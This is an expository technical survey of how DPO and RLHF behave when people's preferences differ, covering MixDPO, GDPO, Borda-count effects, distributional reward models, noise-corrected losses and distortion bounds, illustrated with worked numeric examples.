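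Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, make a related criticism of DPO's use of one fixed β for every comparison. Frequent comparisons dominate the gradient, so common but weak preferences can outweigh rare but strong ones. For example, if 85% of people prefer the short answer by 0.5 in reward and 15% prefer the long one by 4, the long answer has the higher average reward, but the short answer wins 53% of comparisons, so the average update favours it.

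The method treats β as a random quantity and learns its distribution during training. The model's predicted probability of a choice becomes an average over many values of β, some representing decisive people and others nearly indifferent ones. The tests used three datasets. PRISM covers more than 1,500 people and includes prompts about values and controversial subjects. Community Alignment contains judgments from across cultures, though the tests used only its English part. Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset (HH) comes from a smaller and more uniform group.

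A judge model compared each trained model with a version given only supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset, so a 50% win rate means no improvement.

| Win rate | PRISM | Community Alignment | HH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, DPO | 51.1% | 35.9% | 69.3% |
| Pythia-2.8B, log-normal β | 59.6% | 41.2% | 71.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B, gamma β | 62.3% | 47.6% | 58.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, DPO | 65.0% | 70.7% | 71.6% |
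| Llama-3.2-1B, log-normal β | 67.6% | 70.8% | 73.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, gamma β | 67.9% | 67.5% | 54.9% |

With Pythia, DPO gained a lot on HH and almost nothing on PRISM, which fits the idea that mixed preferences weaken training. The Llama results hardly fit this idea, because DPO did about as well on Community Alignment as on HH. The datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of disagreement.

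The log-normal version beat DPO in all six settings, though by less than 0.1 points in one of them. The gamma version gave the largest gain, nearly 12 points with Pythia on Community Alignment, but lost 11 and 17 points on HH. Imai and colleagues conclude that their method improves results for subgroups without reducing overall performance, which is true of PRISM but not of the gamma version on HH.

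They also measured how well ordinary DPO fitted people with different levels of education. Groups that supplied few comparisons tended to have smaller margins in favour of the responses they had chosen. The average-push formula predicts this if those groups disagree with the majority, but less consistent choices within the groups would have a similar effect. Their remedy addresses only differences in how strongly people prefer one response to another. Every value of β is positive, so the method still assumes that everyone agrees on which response is better.

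### How β magnifies a small margin

A small margin can still reflect a large change in the model's behaviour, because the margin includes the factor β. At β = 0.1, a margin of about 0.66 means that training has multiplied the odds of the short answer against the long one by e^(margin/β), or about 760. Without the minority, the factor would have been several billion.

If the reference policy gave the two answers equal probability, the fully trained policy would produce the long answer about once in 760 times, even though 30% of people prefer it and it won 34% of comparisons. With β at 1, the same margin would make the short answer only 1.9 times as probable as the long one, which matches the 66% to 34% split in the data.

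Disagreement can therefore weaken the training signal and still produce a lopsided policy. The average push depends on how well the policy predicts users' choices, and β determines how far the policy must move to make that prediction. A developer who sees small margins on a contested pair can't assume that the model still gives both kinds of answer. A larger β would keep the policy closer to the reference policy on contested pairs, but it would also do so where everyone agrees.

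### Opposed choices on different prompts

When two users disagree, their updates cancel exactly only if both users compared the same two responses to the same prompt. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, report that in large models the gradients of different responses to one prompt tend to have little in common.

In many datasets each pair has only one label, so p for that pair is either 0 or 1. Disagreement then acts through the parameters that different prompts share. In a simplified model, the preference for brevity on each prompt is the sum of a general brevity parameter and a prompt-specific parameter. If one person chooses a short answer about the coffee stain, the general parameter and the coffee parameter rise, and if another person chooses a long answer about descaling a kettle, the general parameter and the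 kettle parameter fall.

The changes to the general parameter cancel, but the changes to the other two remain. The model now prefers short answers about coffee and long answers about kettles, although the difference was between the users, not the topics. It has no length preference on a third prompt, because only a change to the general parameter would have carried over. When users make opposing choices, a model can therefore fit its training comparisons well but learn little that applies to new prompts.

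Researchers often measure this kind of interference by the cosine of the angle between two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the coffee and kettle example it is −0.5. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work by Yu and colleagues, who treat two gradients as conflicting when the cosine is negative and found that averaging such gradients can stall training. Gradients with a positive cosine can still conflict in some parameters. In the paper's own experiments with different wordings of the same tasks, the cosines were fairly high, but many individual parameters still received updates with opposite signs.

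Different preference datasets don't always conflict in this sense. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) used DPO to train models for one objective and then another, and compared the two objectives' gradients. Across four datasets and eight orderings, the average cosine was between −0.007 and +0.028, so the gradients were almost at right angles. The paper describes this as only suggestive evidence against direct opposition, partly because the measurements cover a small set of added parameters and not the whole model.

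Those figures concern separate objectives, not groups of people who want opposite things. The cosine could also be near zero even when the most important changes cancel. If each prompt in the coffee and kettle example had 99 specific parameters instead of one, the cosine would be −0.01, but the changes to the general parameter would still cancel completely.

### Minority opinions during DPO training

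In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) tracked the majority's and the minority's margins separately during DPO training. They used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions on world affairs with answers from people in different countries. GPT-3.5 rephrased each question as small talk and wrote a response for each possible opinion. For every comparison, they sampled the chosen response from one country's distribution of opinions and the rejected response at random from the remaining opinions. They trained GPT-2 Large (0.8 billion parameters) and Pythia-2.8B.

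In both models, the margin rose during training on test comparisons where the chosen response expressed the most common opinion, but was negative and kept falling where it expressed the least common one. This is consistent with the prediction that pooled training lowers the margin for minority preferences.

When two users make opposite choices, their gradients cancel at a margin of zero, but their losses never cancel. The losses are −log σ(h) and −log σ(−h), where h is the margin. Both are always positive, and their sum is smallest at a margin of zero, where it is about 1.39. Yao and colleagues' explanation of the result, that the loss terms can offset each other, is therefore not quite right. Away from zero, the two comparisons together push the margin back towards it. At a margin of 2.2, for instance, the average push is −0.4. A pair of opposite choices therefore has no effect at the start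 of training, and later it limits the margin that other comparisons can build.

### Separating opinions before comparing responses

Their remedy, Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), makes the model state an opinion before it writes a response. Yao and colleagues call this opinion a belief. The probability of a response becomes

π(y | x) = the sum over beliefs b of π(b | x) · π(y | b, x)

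The training loss has a calibration part and a preference part. The calibration part uses the KL divergence to compare the model's probabilities for the beliefs with the proportions in the survey, and adds a supervised term for predicting the belief. The preference part is the DPO loss with the belief added to the input. A comparison from someone who thinks the European Union is doing a very bad job on climate change then trains the model on what to write after stating that belief. A comparison from someone who thinks it is doing a somewhat good job trains the model on a different input, so the two people's choices no longer cancel exactly.

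Under GDPO, the margins rose for both the most common and the least common opinions. The proportions of opinions the models stated also came closer to those in the surveys. The table shows the average Jensen-Shannon distance between the two sets of proportions, which is zero when they are identical.

| Country and model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, GPT-2 Large | 0.261 | 0.385 | 0.188 |
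| United States, Pythia-2.8B | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan, GPT-2 Large | 0.263 | 0.370 | 0.187 |
| Pakistan, Pythia-2.8B | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa, GPT-2 Large | 0.295 | 0.482 | 0.185 |
| South Africa, Pythia-2.8B | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

DPO left every model further from the survey than supervised fine-tuning had. Cancellation was probably only part of the cause, because β was 0.1. On the climate question, 56% of American respondents said "somewhat good" and 24% said "somewhat bad". If the random draw gave each remaining opinion an equal chance of being the rejected one, "somewhat good" won 70% of its comparisons with "somewhat bad" (0.56/0.80), which gives a final margin of 0.85. At a β of 0.1, that margin multiplies the odds of "somewhat good" over "somewhat bad" by about 4,800. Full training would therefore make the majority opinion almost certain, even if all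 the choices had come from one person who answered differently on different days.

Yao and colleagues also trained models with each part of the GDPO loss alone. The calibration part greatly reduced the distance from the survey, but the preference part was not effective at reducing it. The better match therefore comes mainly from training the model directly on the survey proportions, and much less from separating the opposed comparisons. The rising minority margins are better evidence that the separation helps. However, they reflect an easier task than DPO's margins do, because the model already has the minority belief in its input when it compares the two responses.

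A judge model found that 47% to 63% of GDPO's responses matched the belief the model had just stated, compared with 36% to 47% of DPO's. In a test with Amazon reviews of 692 films, where the star rating served as the belief, GDPO again came closest to the real distribution of ratings and produced the most consistent reviews. Training GPT-2 Large for one pass through the data took about 16% longer with GDPO than with DPO.

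Both models are very small by current standards, and GPT-3.5 wrote the opinions in the main experiment, so the results may not carry over to large models or to the way people express their views. The method also needs a separate model for each group and a belief attached to every comparison, which most preference datasets lack. Yao and colleagues suggest that a language model could infer the missing beliefs. They used GPT-4o and GPT-4 to reduce 300 HH examples to 23 underlying statements, such as a rule against promoting illegal activities, but did not train a model on them.

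GDPO trains a model to reproduce the range of opinions in a group, which is useful for simulating survey answers or showing readers what different people think. It is less suited to giving each person the answer they want, unless the model has some information about that person. Suppose 70% of people want a short answer and 30% want a long one. A model that randomly gives short answers 70% of the time and long answers 30% of the time would give 58% of people the length they prefer on average (0.7² + 0.3²), while a model that always gives short answers would satisfy 70%.

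## What one shared model settles on, and how that can be corrected

When people compare only two responses, pooled training stops once the policy predicts the share of people who choose each one. With three or more responses, a single reward function usually can't match a mixed population's choices on every pair, so training settles on a compromise between the pairs.

### Ranking by Borda count

Suppose developers draw both responses in each comparison independently from the same pool. Let p(y, z) be the share of people who choose y over z. Training stops when the pushes on each response balance, which for a response y means

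average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of p(y, z)

The left side is the model's predicted probability that y beats an alternative drawn at random from the pool. The right side is the actual probability that a randomly drawn person prefers y to such an alternative, which is called y's Borda count. The left side rises with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda count always gets a higher learned reward.

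Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved this for reward models in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). Shirali and colleagues adapted the result to DPO, where the Borda count determines which responses the policy raises most relative to the reference policy. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to give any response any reward. It gives the order of the learned rewards but not their sizes.

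Borda count is an old voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks a rival lower. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) uses it in its main example of a training loss that acts as a voting rule even when its designers meant to stay neutral.

If everyone shares one reward function, ranking responses by Borda count is the same as ranking them by reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda ranking also matches the ranking by average reward in a mixed population if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. The two rankings can differ when some responses divide people more than others.

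### A summary length that few people want

Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common user types, who want summaries of different lengths.

| Reward | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Short and long summaries have a higher average reward than the medium summary, but the medium summary narrowly wins the Borda count. Types A and C each choose medium over short 73% of the time, and type B does so 5% of the time, which averages to 50.3%. The figures for medium against long are the same, and short and long each win half of their comparisons with each other.

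Type B's reward gap between short and medium is three times as large as the opposite gap of type A or type C. It moves type B's choices 45 percentage points away from an even split, while the smaller gaps move the choices of types A and C 23 points each, so together types A and C narrowly outweigh type B, by 46 points to 45.

DPO would learn a reward margin of only 0.013 for medium summaries over each of the other lengths. With β at 0.1 and a reference policy that produces all three lengths equally often, the trained policy would write medium summaries 36% of the time. The policy that maximises average reward under the same penalty would write them less than 2% of the time. DPO would give users an average reward of 1.21, compared with 1.22 before training and 1.33 under the better policy. Most of the loss is therefore improvement that DPO fails to make, although a smaller β would make medium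 summaries more common and the loss larger.

Siththaranjan and colleagues offer another way to see why strong preferences count for so little. If each person always picks the response they like better, the Borda count of a response is its average percentile, meaning the share of alternatives it beats for each person, averaged over everyone. Someone who would be badly harmed by a response can only rank it last, which lowers its average no more than a last-place ranking from someone who finds it slightly annoying.

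Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Pooled training then teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but seriously harms the students who need it. The researchers also warn against the opposite mistake, since a model that caters to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

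Borda count can also reward dishonest choices. A person who wants short summaries and expects medium ones to win could choose long over medium whenever the two are compared, even if they prefer medium. This lowers the Borda count of medium summaries and helps short ones. Paid contractors may have little reason to do this, but users who care how the model turns out might.

### Dependence on the responses sampled

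The Borda count of a response depends on which alternatives it is compared with, so the way developers collect comparisons affects the result. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with two equally common user types and three responses. One type gives the responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward. If the third response makes up 2% of the pool and the other two are equally common, DPO ranks the second response above the first. If the third response's share rises to 4%, DPO reverses that order, although nobody's preferences have changed and neither type likes the third response best.

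When one model is trained on a mixed population, its rewards are a compromise between the pairs, and this compromise favours the pairs that appear most often in training. Collecting more comparisons does not solve this. In a population that shares one reward function, a single set of rewards fits every pair, so the sampling frequencies make no difference once there is enough data.

Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They grouped respondents by political leaning, estimated each group's rewards from its answers, and calculated how the Borda ranking would change if the options were sampled differently. For 306 of the 1,519 questions (20%), non-uniform sampling could change the ranking, and for 136 of those the top option changed. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough to change the ranking.

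For one question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With uniform sampling, "not too likely" won the Borda count, although each political group ranked it second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward.

The test shows that the order can change, but not that ordinary data collection often changes it. Shirali and colleagues searched for the smallest change in sampling that would reorder the options, and 80% of the questions kept their ranking under every distribution that still included all the options. The Borda and average-reward rankings agreed on most questions, possibly because the political groups often answered alike. Survey answers are also very different from comparisons between chatbot responses.

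Public leaderboards have the same weakness. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by fitting one Bradley-Terry model to users' choices between pairs of anonymous answers. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) points out that Chatbot Arena deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often, which could affect the ranking when users have different needs.

### Reward models that show disagreement

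An ordinary reward model gives the same middling score to a response everyone finds acceptable and to one that half of people love and half hate. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each response.

One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and treats the score as normally distributed. Its loss for a comparison in which someone chose a over b is

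−log Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which plays the part of the logistic function. A categorical version gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. The model can learn the spread without knowing who chose what, because a divisive response beats good rivals and loses to bad ones more often than a single score would predict. However, the loss treats the two scores as independent, while in reality one person judges both responses. The spread is therefore better at locating disagreement than at measuring it.

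The main experiment used Anthropic's HH dataset. Contractors had been instructed to choose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The reward model's input did not include the instruction, so the instruction acted as a hidden difference between user types.

To measure how much this mattered, they calculated what share of the variation in scores came from differences between responses rather than from the spread within each response's scores. In the mean-and-variance model, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons and only 0.53 for both together. The categorical model followed the same pattern, at 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

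They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. For each prompt, each reward model scored one safe and one harmful answer. The cautious versions in the table score a response by the 1st percentile of its distribution instead of its mean.

| Reward model | Trained on | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
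| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional models did worse than the standard one until they scored responses cautiously. The cautious categorical model then failed about half as often as the standard model, but lost two points of accuracy on helpfulness. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a chatbot with these reward models, so the experiment does not show how many harmful answers users would receive.

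A cautious score suits safety better than taste, because it penalises any response that people disagree about. In the summary-length example, all three types give the medium summary a reward of 1, so it would also get the highest cautious score.

### Correcting DPO for differences between people

Detecting disagreement does not reveal which response has the highest average reward. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably rank responses by average reward from anonymous comparisons. If we multiply all of a population's rewards by 100 and add 99 indifferent people for every original member, the average reward of each response stays the same. But 99% of the choices are now coin flips, so every response wins between 49.5% and 50.5% of its comparisons with any other. A larger multiplier, with proportionally more indifferent people, can bring these win rates arbitrarily close to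 50%. Populations with opposite rankings can therefore produce almost identical data, and no fixed number of comparisons is always enough to tell them apart.

**Adding a variance term.** Ordinary DPO predicts people's choices from the average reward gap and ignores how much the gap varies between people. Shirali and colleagues add the next term of a Taylor expansion, which gives a predicted probability of

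σ(h) + (α/2) · σ''(h) · V

Here V is the variance of the reward gap across people, σ'' is the second derivative of the logistic function, and α sets the strength of the correction. The theory suggests α = 1, and α = 0 gives ordinary DPO.

In the population where one half prefers the short answer by a reward gap of 0.5 and the other half by 4, the average gap is 2.25, but ordinary DPO settles on a margin of about 1.4. V is 3.06 for this population, and the corrected formula predicts that 79.8% of choices favour the short answer at the average gap. The actual share is 80.2%, so the corrected margin can stay close to 2.25.

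Estimating V requires at least two choices from the same person. A dataset that doesn't link choices by person gives only the overall share who chose each response, which does not show how much people differ. Linked choices show how often the same person makes a given pair of choices. Shirali and colleagues train an additional model to predict this and calculate the variance from its output. The linked choices can be about different prompts, so a dataset with anonymous but consistent user numbers would be enough.

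The correction was tested in a small simulation with 40 prompts, 40 responses and three user types. DPO favoured a compromise between the types, while the policy with the highest average reward favoured responses on either side of it. With α at 1, the corrected version favoured the better responses, and larger values of α brought it closer to the best policy.

The correction does not help in every case. At a margin of zero, σ'' is also zero, so the corrected prediction is still 50%. As long as α times V is less than 4, the prediction rises steadily with the margin, so fitting a pair exactly gives a positive margin to the response chosen more than half the time. In the summary-length example, V is about 3.6 for medium against short, so with α at 1, medium would still come first even if the developers knew the variances exactly. The correction fails there because one strong preference opposes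 two mild ones, and the variance does not show which side has the strong preference.

**Keeping only unanimous choices.** If developers can get a label from every user type on every pair, a simple change to DPO finds the policy with the highest average reward. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds that a person chooses a over b are e raised to the power of their reward gap. The odds that everybody chooses a, as opposed to everybody choosing b, are the product of the individual odds, so the reward gaps add up. Among unanimous pairs, the probability of a is

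σ(number of types × average reward gap)

The corrected loss therefore works like DPO, except that it discards every pair on which the types disagree and multiplies the margin by the number of types. It assumes that the types are equally common.

In the summary-length example, the three types agree on medium over short 2.5% of the time and on short over medium 6.9% of the time. Short wins 73% of these unanimous choices, which correctly implies that its average reward is 1/3 higher. But the method discards more than 90% of the data. It also depends heavily on the Bradley-Terry assumption, because the types agree on medium only when type B makes a choice that is unusual for it. Unanimity becomes rarer with more types, and ten undecided types would agree on only about one pair in 500.

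Shirali and colleagues prove that no direct loss can avoid this waste when choices follow Bradley-Terry and there are at least four equally common types. The result covers losses that depend on the prompt and responses only through the probabilities that the trained policy and the reference policy give them. Any such loss that reliably finds the best policy must ignore the pairs with disagreement.

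The proof works out how far each pattern of disagreement should push the margin. At the correct margin, the average push must be zero for every possible combination of preference strengths. Shirali and colleagues consider cases in which some types almost always choose a, others almost always choose b, and their effects on the average reward gap cancel. The remaining types can then have any preferences, and a split vote satisfies the condition in every case only if its push is zero.

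**Relabelling with average rewards.** The theorem applies only to methods that train directly on people's choices. A developer can instead train a reward model for each user type, average the models' scores, and use the average to choose the better response in each pair. DPO can then train on the new labels. This uses the information in disagreements and still aims at the average reward, but the developer must know each person's type and train several reward models.

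Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimous loss on Llama-3-8B. They kept the prompts and responses from the HH dataset but replaced the human choices with those of three simulated user types, who preferred long, short and medium-length conversations. For the ordinary methods, one randomly chosen type labelled each pair. The table shows how often the resulting model ranked two test responses in the same order as the average reward.

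| | Ordinary training | Unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| DPO | 67.4% | 71.7% |

The unanimous labels improved the result in all five repetitions, by 1.0 to 8.7 points for DPO. However, the labelling budgets were not equal. For each pair, Shirali and colleagues repeatedly sampled choices from all three types until the choices agreed, so no pair was lost. Real people would have to make many more choices to produce that dataset, and ordinary training might also have improved with the extra labels. DPO with unanimous labels still did much worse than an ordinary reward model, so in this experiment the choice of training method mattered more than the correction.

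### Whether average reward is the right target

All of these corrections aim at the average reward. Shirali and colleagues defend this target by arguing that adding a constant to one type's reward for every response changes none of that type's choices, so comparison data can't determine the constant. A rule for combining rewards should therefore give the same ranking whatever the constants are. If the rule also scores each response using only people's rewards for that response, then under mild conditions it must be a weighted sum of those rewards, possibly with a constant added. Giving everyone equal weight leads to the average.

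The argument excludes the rule of choosing the response that is best for the worst-off group. In the summary-length example, this rule chooses medium, because its lowest reward across the types is 1, compared with 0 for short and long. Adding 10 to all the rewards of types B and C changes nobody's choices, but it makes type A the worst-off group for every response, and the rule then chooses long. The average reward of every summary rises by 6.67, so the ranking by average reward stays the same.

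A worst-off rule could avoid the problem of unknown constants by measuring each group's gain over what the reference policy already gives it, since the constants would cancel. The argument doesn't apply to such a rule because it scores a response partly by people's rewards for other responses. Borda count is exempt for the same reason.

Rewards may also not be comparable between people. Bradley-Terry measures the strength of a preference by how consistently somebody chooses. Suppose two people care equally about brevity, but one reads carefully and picks the short answer 98% of the time, while the other is distracted and picks it 62% of the time. Their estimated reward gaps are 3.9 and 0.5, so averaging their rewards gives the careful reader about eight times as much influence. We can't tell from the choices whether the second person cares less or pays less attention.

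A developer who distrusts such comparisons has some reason to prefer Borda count, which limits how much influence a strong preference can give anyone. The result would still depend on which alternatives were sampled. Shirali and colleagues accept that the choice of target is a social and political question. They suggest that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people, and that in some cases choice probabilities may be a better basis than rewards.

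Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF in 2024. Gölz and colleagues describe it as one of the methods that sort people into clusters, learn a reward model for each cluster, and then maximise the reward of the worst-off cluster. This protects a small group from being outvoted, but the result can depend on how the developer draws the clusters and sets the zero point of each reward model.

Group robust preference optimisation, which Ramesh and colleagues proposed in the same year, applies a similar idea to the DPO loss by giving more weight to the groups whose comparisons the policy predicts worst. The loss depends only on reward gaps, so the unknown constants do not affect it. But a group that chooses almost at random will always have a loss near 0.69, however well the policy serves it, and could be given more weight for that reason.

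When two groups want opposite things, minimising the loss of the worst-off group can leave the model's preference unchanged. In the population where 70% prefer the short answer to the coffee question and 30% prefer the long one, both groups have the same loss at a margin of zero, and any other margin raises the loss of one of them. The robust solution therefore keeps the reference policy's preference between the two answers, which protects the minority but gives the majority no improvement.

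### How far pooled training can fall short

A developer who accepts average welfare as the target can still use a method that misses it. Gölz and colleagues measure how badly a method can miss by its distortion. In the worst possible population, this is the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the achievable average utility.

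They put everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that a person chooses a over b with probability σ(k · (u(a) − u(b))), where k sets how closely choices follow utility. They write k as β, but it is unrelated to the β in DPO. If people choose their worst response over their best one 1% of the time, k is about 4.6.

Some loss is then unavoidable. When each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

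(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

which is about 2.34 for a k of 4.6. To see why, suppose 19% of people get a utility of 1 from one special response and nothing from the others. The remaining 81% get 0.1 from every response except the special one. Every response then wins about half of its comparisons with every other, so nothing in the data identifies the special response. Yet its average utility is 0.19, while that of the others is 0.08.

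If there is no limit on how far the policy can move from the reference policy, RLHF ends up always producing the winner of the Borda count. Its distortion is then more than 2.34 and at most 2.34², or about 5.5. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

When the policy must stay close to the reference policy, the distortion of both methods can grow exponentially with *k*. Suppose 99% of the responses in the comparisons are copies of a response *c*. Most people love *c*, get little from *a* (utility 0.22) and get nothing from *b*. A minority of 4% love *b* and get nothing from the others. Because of this minority, *b* beats *c* in 4.9% of comparisons, while *a* beats *c* in 4.6%, so training gives *b* a higher reward than *a*. This matters if the reference policy almost never produces *c*, because the trained policy then can't produce it much either. RLHF then chooses *b*, with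 an average utility of 0.04, although *a* would provide 0.21.

The distortion can have no upper limit if developers select the two responses in a pair together instead of drawing them independently. Gölz and colleagues don't know how large the distortion can get when the comparisons come from the reference policy itself, where the mismatch in this example can't arise.

An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee of 2.34 in all of these settings. It looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every other allowed policy, so it doesn't need to fit a single reward to each response. This better guarantee does not lead to a better result in every population. In the summary-length example, the medium summary beats both others, so Nash learning without a limit on the policy would also choose it.

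These bounds describe the worst populations that Gölz and colleagues could construct, so they can't be used to estimate how much real users lose. They also treat utilities on the common 0-to-1 scale as comparable between people.

### One standard for truth and safety

A developer who can identify user types may still want a single policy for questions of truth or safety. Shirali and colleagues note that on these questions a broadly accepted standard can matter more than individual taste. The two people with the coffee stain can reasonably get answers of different lengths, but both need to know whether hot water will shrink the jumper.

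This is a good reason to give everyone the same facts and the same protection from harm, but not a reason to let pooled comparisons decide what those facts and protections should be. Both Borda count and average reward treat a false belief as a preference like any other, so a popular mistake can win under either. On a factual question, it makes more sense to treat disagreement as error and collect expert labels or check the answer than to balance the two sides.

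The jailbreak results raise a similar safety concern, since adding helpfulness comparisons to the harmlessness ones made the reward model prefer harmful answers much more often. A developer still needs both kinds of comparison, because the model trained only on harmlessness was useless for judging helpfulness. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that if the dataset records which instruction the contractors followed, the developer can train separate reward models and combine them explicitly. The developer then decides how much helpfulness can outweigh a risk of harm, instead of leaving that balance to the mix of comparisons.

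## What anonymous comparisons reveal about hidden groups

Suppose 66% of the people who compare a short and a long answer choose the short one. They could all belong to one user type that picks the short answer 66% of the time. Or 70% of them could prefer the short answer and 30% the long one, with everyone picking the answer they prefer 90% of the time. If each person compares the pair once and nobody records who chose what, more votes make the 66% estimate more precise but can't show which population produced it.

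### Asking the same person twice

A second vote from the same person separates the two cases. If there is only one type, a person's two votes agree 55% of the time (0.66² + 0.34²). In the 70/30 population, they agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Two different people agree 55% of the time in both populations, so hidden groups are present when people agree with themselves more often than with each other. Fifty people voting twice would usually be enough to tell the populations apart, since about 28 would repeat their choice in the first and 41 in the second.

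The test assumes that the second vote is independent of the first. Someone who remembers their earlier answer may repeat it to be consistent, which would make a uniform population look divided. Developers can leave time between the two votes, or use two different pairs that each compare a short answer with a long one. Using different pairs only works if each person wants the same length on both topics.

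Two votes from each person can show that people differ, but not exactly how. A 60/40 population whose groups choose the short answer 96% and 21% of the time gives the same 66% overall and 82% agreement as the 70/30 population. With three votes each, 51.1% of people in the 70/30 population would choose the short answer every time, compared with 53.5% in the 60/40 population, but detecting that difference would take thousands of people.

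### Treating disagreement as error

Training methods designed for labelling errors settle the question by assumption. The corrected DPO loss of Chowdhury and colleagues takes the ordinary loss for the recorded choice, subtracts part of the loss for the opposite choice, and rescales the result:

[(1 − ε) · loss(recorded choice) − ε · loss(opposite choice)] / (1 − 2ε)

If ε is the assumed share of reversed choices, training stops when the policy predicts (p − ε)/(1 − 2ε) instead of p. With p at 0.66 and ε at 0.3, the prediction is 0.90, so the final margin rises from 0.66 to 2.20.

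The correction is right if 30% of the labels are wrong, but in the 70/30 population it treats the minority's preferences as mistakes. If everyone shares the same mild preference and makes no errors, it turns that mild preference into a strong one. The dataset looks the same in all three cases.

An older method, conservative DPO, assumes the same errors but adds the loss for the opposite choice instead of subtracting it. It would turn 66% into 56%. In the film-review test with 40% of choices reversed, it averaged a score of 0.83, worse than ordinary DPO.

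The theory behind the corrected loss treats ε as known, and Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing it by cross-validation, which tests several values on held-out data. But held-out votes from the same population also split 66/34. A policy that predicts 66% fits them best, which favours an ε of zero, and every policy that ranks the short answer first gets the same accuracy. Choosing ε properly requires some outside check on which choices are wrong. If ε were set too high, at 0.3 for example, a pair that splits 82/18 would have a target of 1.3. No prediction can reach that, so the margin would keep growing.

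On Anthropic's HH dataset, with ε set to 0.1, the corrected method improved Llama-2-7B's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses by 51.2% over supervised fine-tuning, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO. This shows that the correction can help on real data, but not that the discounted choices were errors. The HH contractors worked under two instructions, so some of the apparent errors may have been people correctly following the other instruction.

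*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) allows for uncertainty about the preference probabilities. It reports better robustness to noisy preferences than earlier DPO variants. In this example, however, the 66% is exact, and the uncertainty is about who produced it.

### Why a choice among three reveals more

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that user types can't be identified from one choice between two responses per person, even with infinitely many people. In their proof, half the population has exactly the opposite tastes to the other half, so every comparison splits 50/50 whatever those tastes are.

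The argument extends to uneven splits. Under Bradley-Terry, two people with opposite tastes together cast the same expected votes as two people who don't care. In the 70/30 population, we can match each member of the minority with a member of the majority and replace both with indifferent people. This leaves 40% who want brevity and 60% who don't care, with the same vote shares in every comparison.

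The table adds a medium answer halfway between the other two. People who care about length have a reward gap of 2.2 at each step, and the single type has a gap of 0.66.

| | One type | 70/30 split | 40% want brevity, 60% indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose short over medium | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| Choose short over long | 79% | 70% | 70% |
| Repeat their choice between short and medium | 55% | 82% | 63% |
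| Choose short from all three | 56% | 63% | 56% |
| Choose medium from all three | 29% | 10% | 24% |
| Choose long from all three | 15% | 27% | 20% |

Anonymous comparisons can rule out a population of a single type here, because the short answer beats the long one too rarely. They can't distinguish a population with opposed tastes from an indifferent one, but a choice among all three answers can, because people with opposed tastes rarely pick the medium answer, while indifferent people pick it a third of the time.

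The difference matters to a developer considering always giving short answers. The average reward is the same in both populations (though anonymous comparisons can't reveal average reward in general). But in one population nobody minds the short answers, while in the other, 30% of users get the answer they like least.

MixDPO can confuse these two populations, because it lets preferences differ in strength but not in direction, as Imai and colleagues acknowledge. During training, the variance of the learned strengths fell quickly on HH and stayed higher on PRISM and Community Alignment. Imai and colleagues interpret this variance as a measure of how mixed each dataset is, but high variance could come from opposed tastes as well as differences in strength.

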